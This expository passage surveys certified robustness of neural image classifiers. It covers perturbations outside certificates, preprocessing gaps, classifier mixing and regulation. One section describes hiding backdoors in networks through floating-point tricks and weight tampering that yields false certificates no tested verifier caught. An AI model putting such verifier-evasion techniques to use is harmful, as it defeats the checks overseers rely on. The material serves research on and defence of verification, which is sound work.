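| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
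|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Image retrieval, average precision | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

High noise stopped all the attacks tested but made every task less accurate. Low noise preserved accuracy, but one attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%.

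### Changes outside the certified set

A certificate gives no protection against a change outside its perturbation set, even if the change looks minor. Painting a black 3 × 3 square white on a CIFAR-10 image alters 27 numbers by 1 each, an ℓ2 change of 5.2, while the usual test radius is 0.14. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can be an even larger change. If the left half is black and the right half white, the shift alters 96 numbers by 1 each, an ℓ2 change of 9.8.

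Such changes also occur without an attacker. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, rotating images lowered the small DINOv2 model's classification accuracy from 94.9% to 82.6% and its retrieval precision from 84.5% to 28.6%. Blur, greyscale conversion and JPEG compression had little effect on classification.

A large certified radius can also include changes that should alter the label. Turning ten pixels of a handwritten digit from black to white is an ℓ2 change of about 3.2, and it may turn one digit into another. A certificate with that radius would then guarantee that the classifier gives the new digit the old label.

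Researchers can certify some of these other sets, but each needs its own method. For patches, a classifier can vote over partial views of the image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier sees 32 overlapping bands, each four pixels wide and wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight bands. Each affected vote can switch from the winning class to its closest rival, reducing the lead by two, so no such patch can change the answer if the lead is more than 16 votes. This takes 32 passes, and each vote uses only an eighth of the image, which makes it less accurate.

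A rotation has only one unknown, the angle, so a verifier can divide the permitted angles into small ranges and bound the classifier's scores over each. This requires many verification runs for one image. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate that measures changes to the input in edits and needs only a single pass. Separate proofs for patches and rotations do not cover a rotated image with a patch on it.

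### Shifted data and preprocessing

An offline estimate assumes that the traffic resembles the test images. If a camera moves to a darker site, both the clean accuracy and the share of certified predictions may change. Online certificates are still valid there, because each is computed for the input received, but they do not show whether the classifier has become less accurate.

A certificate covers changes to the numbers that enter the network, but an attacker may alter the image before preprocessing steps such as resizing, cropping and rescaling. Many systems divide every value by the dataset's standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. This multiplies all distances by about four, so a radius of 0.5 computed after this step protects against changes of only about 0.125 in the original pixel values.

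Rounding a resized image to whole brightness steps is hard to account for in a robustness proof, because two almost identical images can round to different values. Rounding alone can change an ImageNet image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.76, more than five times the usual test radius of 0.14. A proof about the whole system has to include every preprocessing step, including this one.

### False certificates from rounding and software errors

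Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding in a network's calculations can invalidate certificates from a certifier that uses exact fractions and is formally proven correct. On three networks running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Murray searched for and found certified inputs whose class changed within the certified distance. The distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice.

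The search found no false certificates for unaltered test images at the usual radii. Most certified images have margins well above the minimum required for certification, and this surplus is usually much larger than the rounding error. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* reports an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. The two results are compatible because an image tested at the largest radius the certifier allows has no surplus margin.

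Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, so the certificates hardly change, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that can exceed the margin.

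| Tampered network | False certificates found | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, because the search could have missed others. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the tampering.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the computer that runs them. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot hold the intermediate result. A network can use the result of such a sum to switch on hidden behaviour. The order of additions can also serve as a trigger, and on parallel hardware that order may vary between runs. None of the verifiers tested in the paper detected these backdoors.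 Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

Programming errors have also produced false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share of the images.

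Some of these problems have practical solutions. Murray computes an upper limit on how much rounding can change the scores anywhere within the radius, then requires the margin to exceed this amount as well as the usual threshold. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had disproved and took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It reduced certified accuracy noticeably only on CIFAR-10, and measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of that loss. However, it covers only fully connected networks with simple activations, and the program itself has not been formally verified.

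### Mixing an accurate classifier with a certified one

Instead of switching to an accurate classifier when a certificate fails, a system can combine the two classifiers on every input. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average their class probabilities:

mixed probability of class i = (1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x),

where g is the accurate classifier, h is the certified one, and α is at least one half. The proof assumes nothing about g. In the worst case, an attack makes g give the right class a probability of 0 and another class a probability of 1, which lowers the right class's lead by 1 − α. The mixed answer therefore stays the same if h keeps a lead of at least

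(1 − α)/α

throughout the radius. At α = 0.8, h needs a lead of 0.25. At α = 0.6 it needs 0.67, and at α = 0.5 it would have to be completely certain.

Mixing shrinks the certified radius. Suppose h gives the right class a lead of 0.7 and each of its probabilities has Lipschitz constant L. On its own, h has a certified radius of 0.35/L, and mixing at α = 0.8 reduces this to about 0.23/L. Mixing also lets g correct mistakes on unaltered images where h is unsure, but the method cannot certify those corrected answers because all its certificates rely on h being right.

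Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi mixed an accurate CIFAR-10 network, which scored 97.25%, with a smoothed classifier. They compared the mixture with a single smoothed classifier that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. Using a general Lipschitz bound for both, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter bound designed for smoothing, the single classifier certified more images. An operator who already uses smoothing would choose the tighter bound, so this experiment gives little reason to mix. Lipschitz networks may benefit more from mixing, but the researchers only imitated one by applying the general bound to a smoothed classifier.

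Mixing has worked much better with adversarially trained networks, although their robustness is then tested with attacks and not proved. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), an additional network chooses the mixing weight α for each image. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the mixture had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was about ten points higher than that of its robust component alone, and its accuracy under attack was about four points lower. On CIFAR-10, where the robust component already had 93.25% clean accuracy, mixing raised clean accuracy by only two points.

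*MixedNUTS* adjusts the robust classifier's scores with a three-parameter formula that makes its confident answers count for more, and it needs no additional network. On CIFAR-100 this raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.87 points. Both methods rely on adversarially trained networks usually being more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack. Certified networks would need the same property for mixing to recover as much accuracy without losing most of their certificates.

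### What standards and law ask for

European law requires some AI systems to be robust but does not require certificates. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions to state their accuracy. It also calls for measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate. It does not specify a perturbation set, a radius or a method of proof, so a provider could probably rely on attack tests.

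Lorenz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that European guidelines and legislation adopt the combination of a model, a verifier and a fallback. The adopted article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but not verifiers.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify the stability and robustness of the trained model, and then to verify them again for the model as implemented. The second check matters because a proof about the trained weights may not hold for the software that runs on the aircraft.

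ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but sets no minimum certified accuracy. The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial inputs. It also discusses how these defences reduce accuracy and require more computation, and following it is voluntary. A provider using certificates therefore still has to choose the perturbation set and justify that choice for the application.
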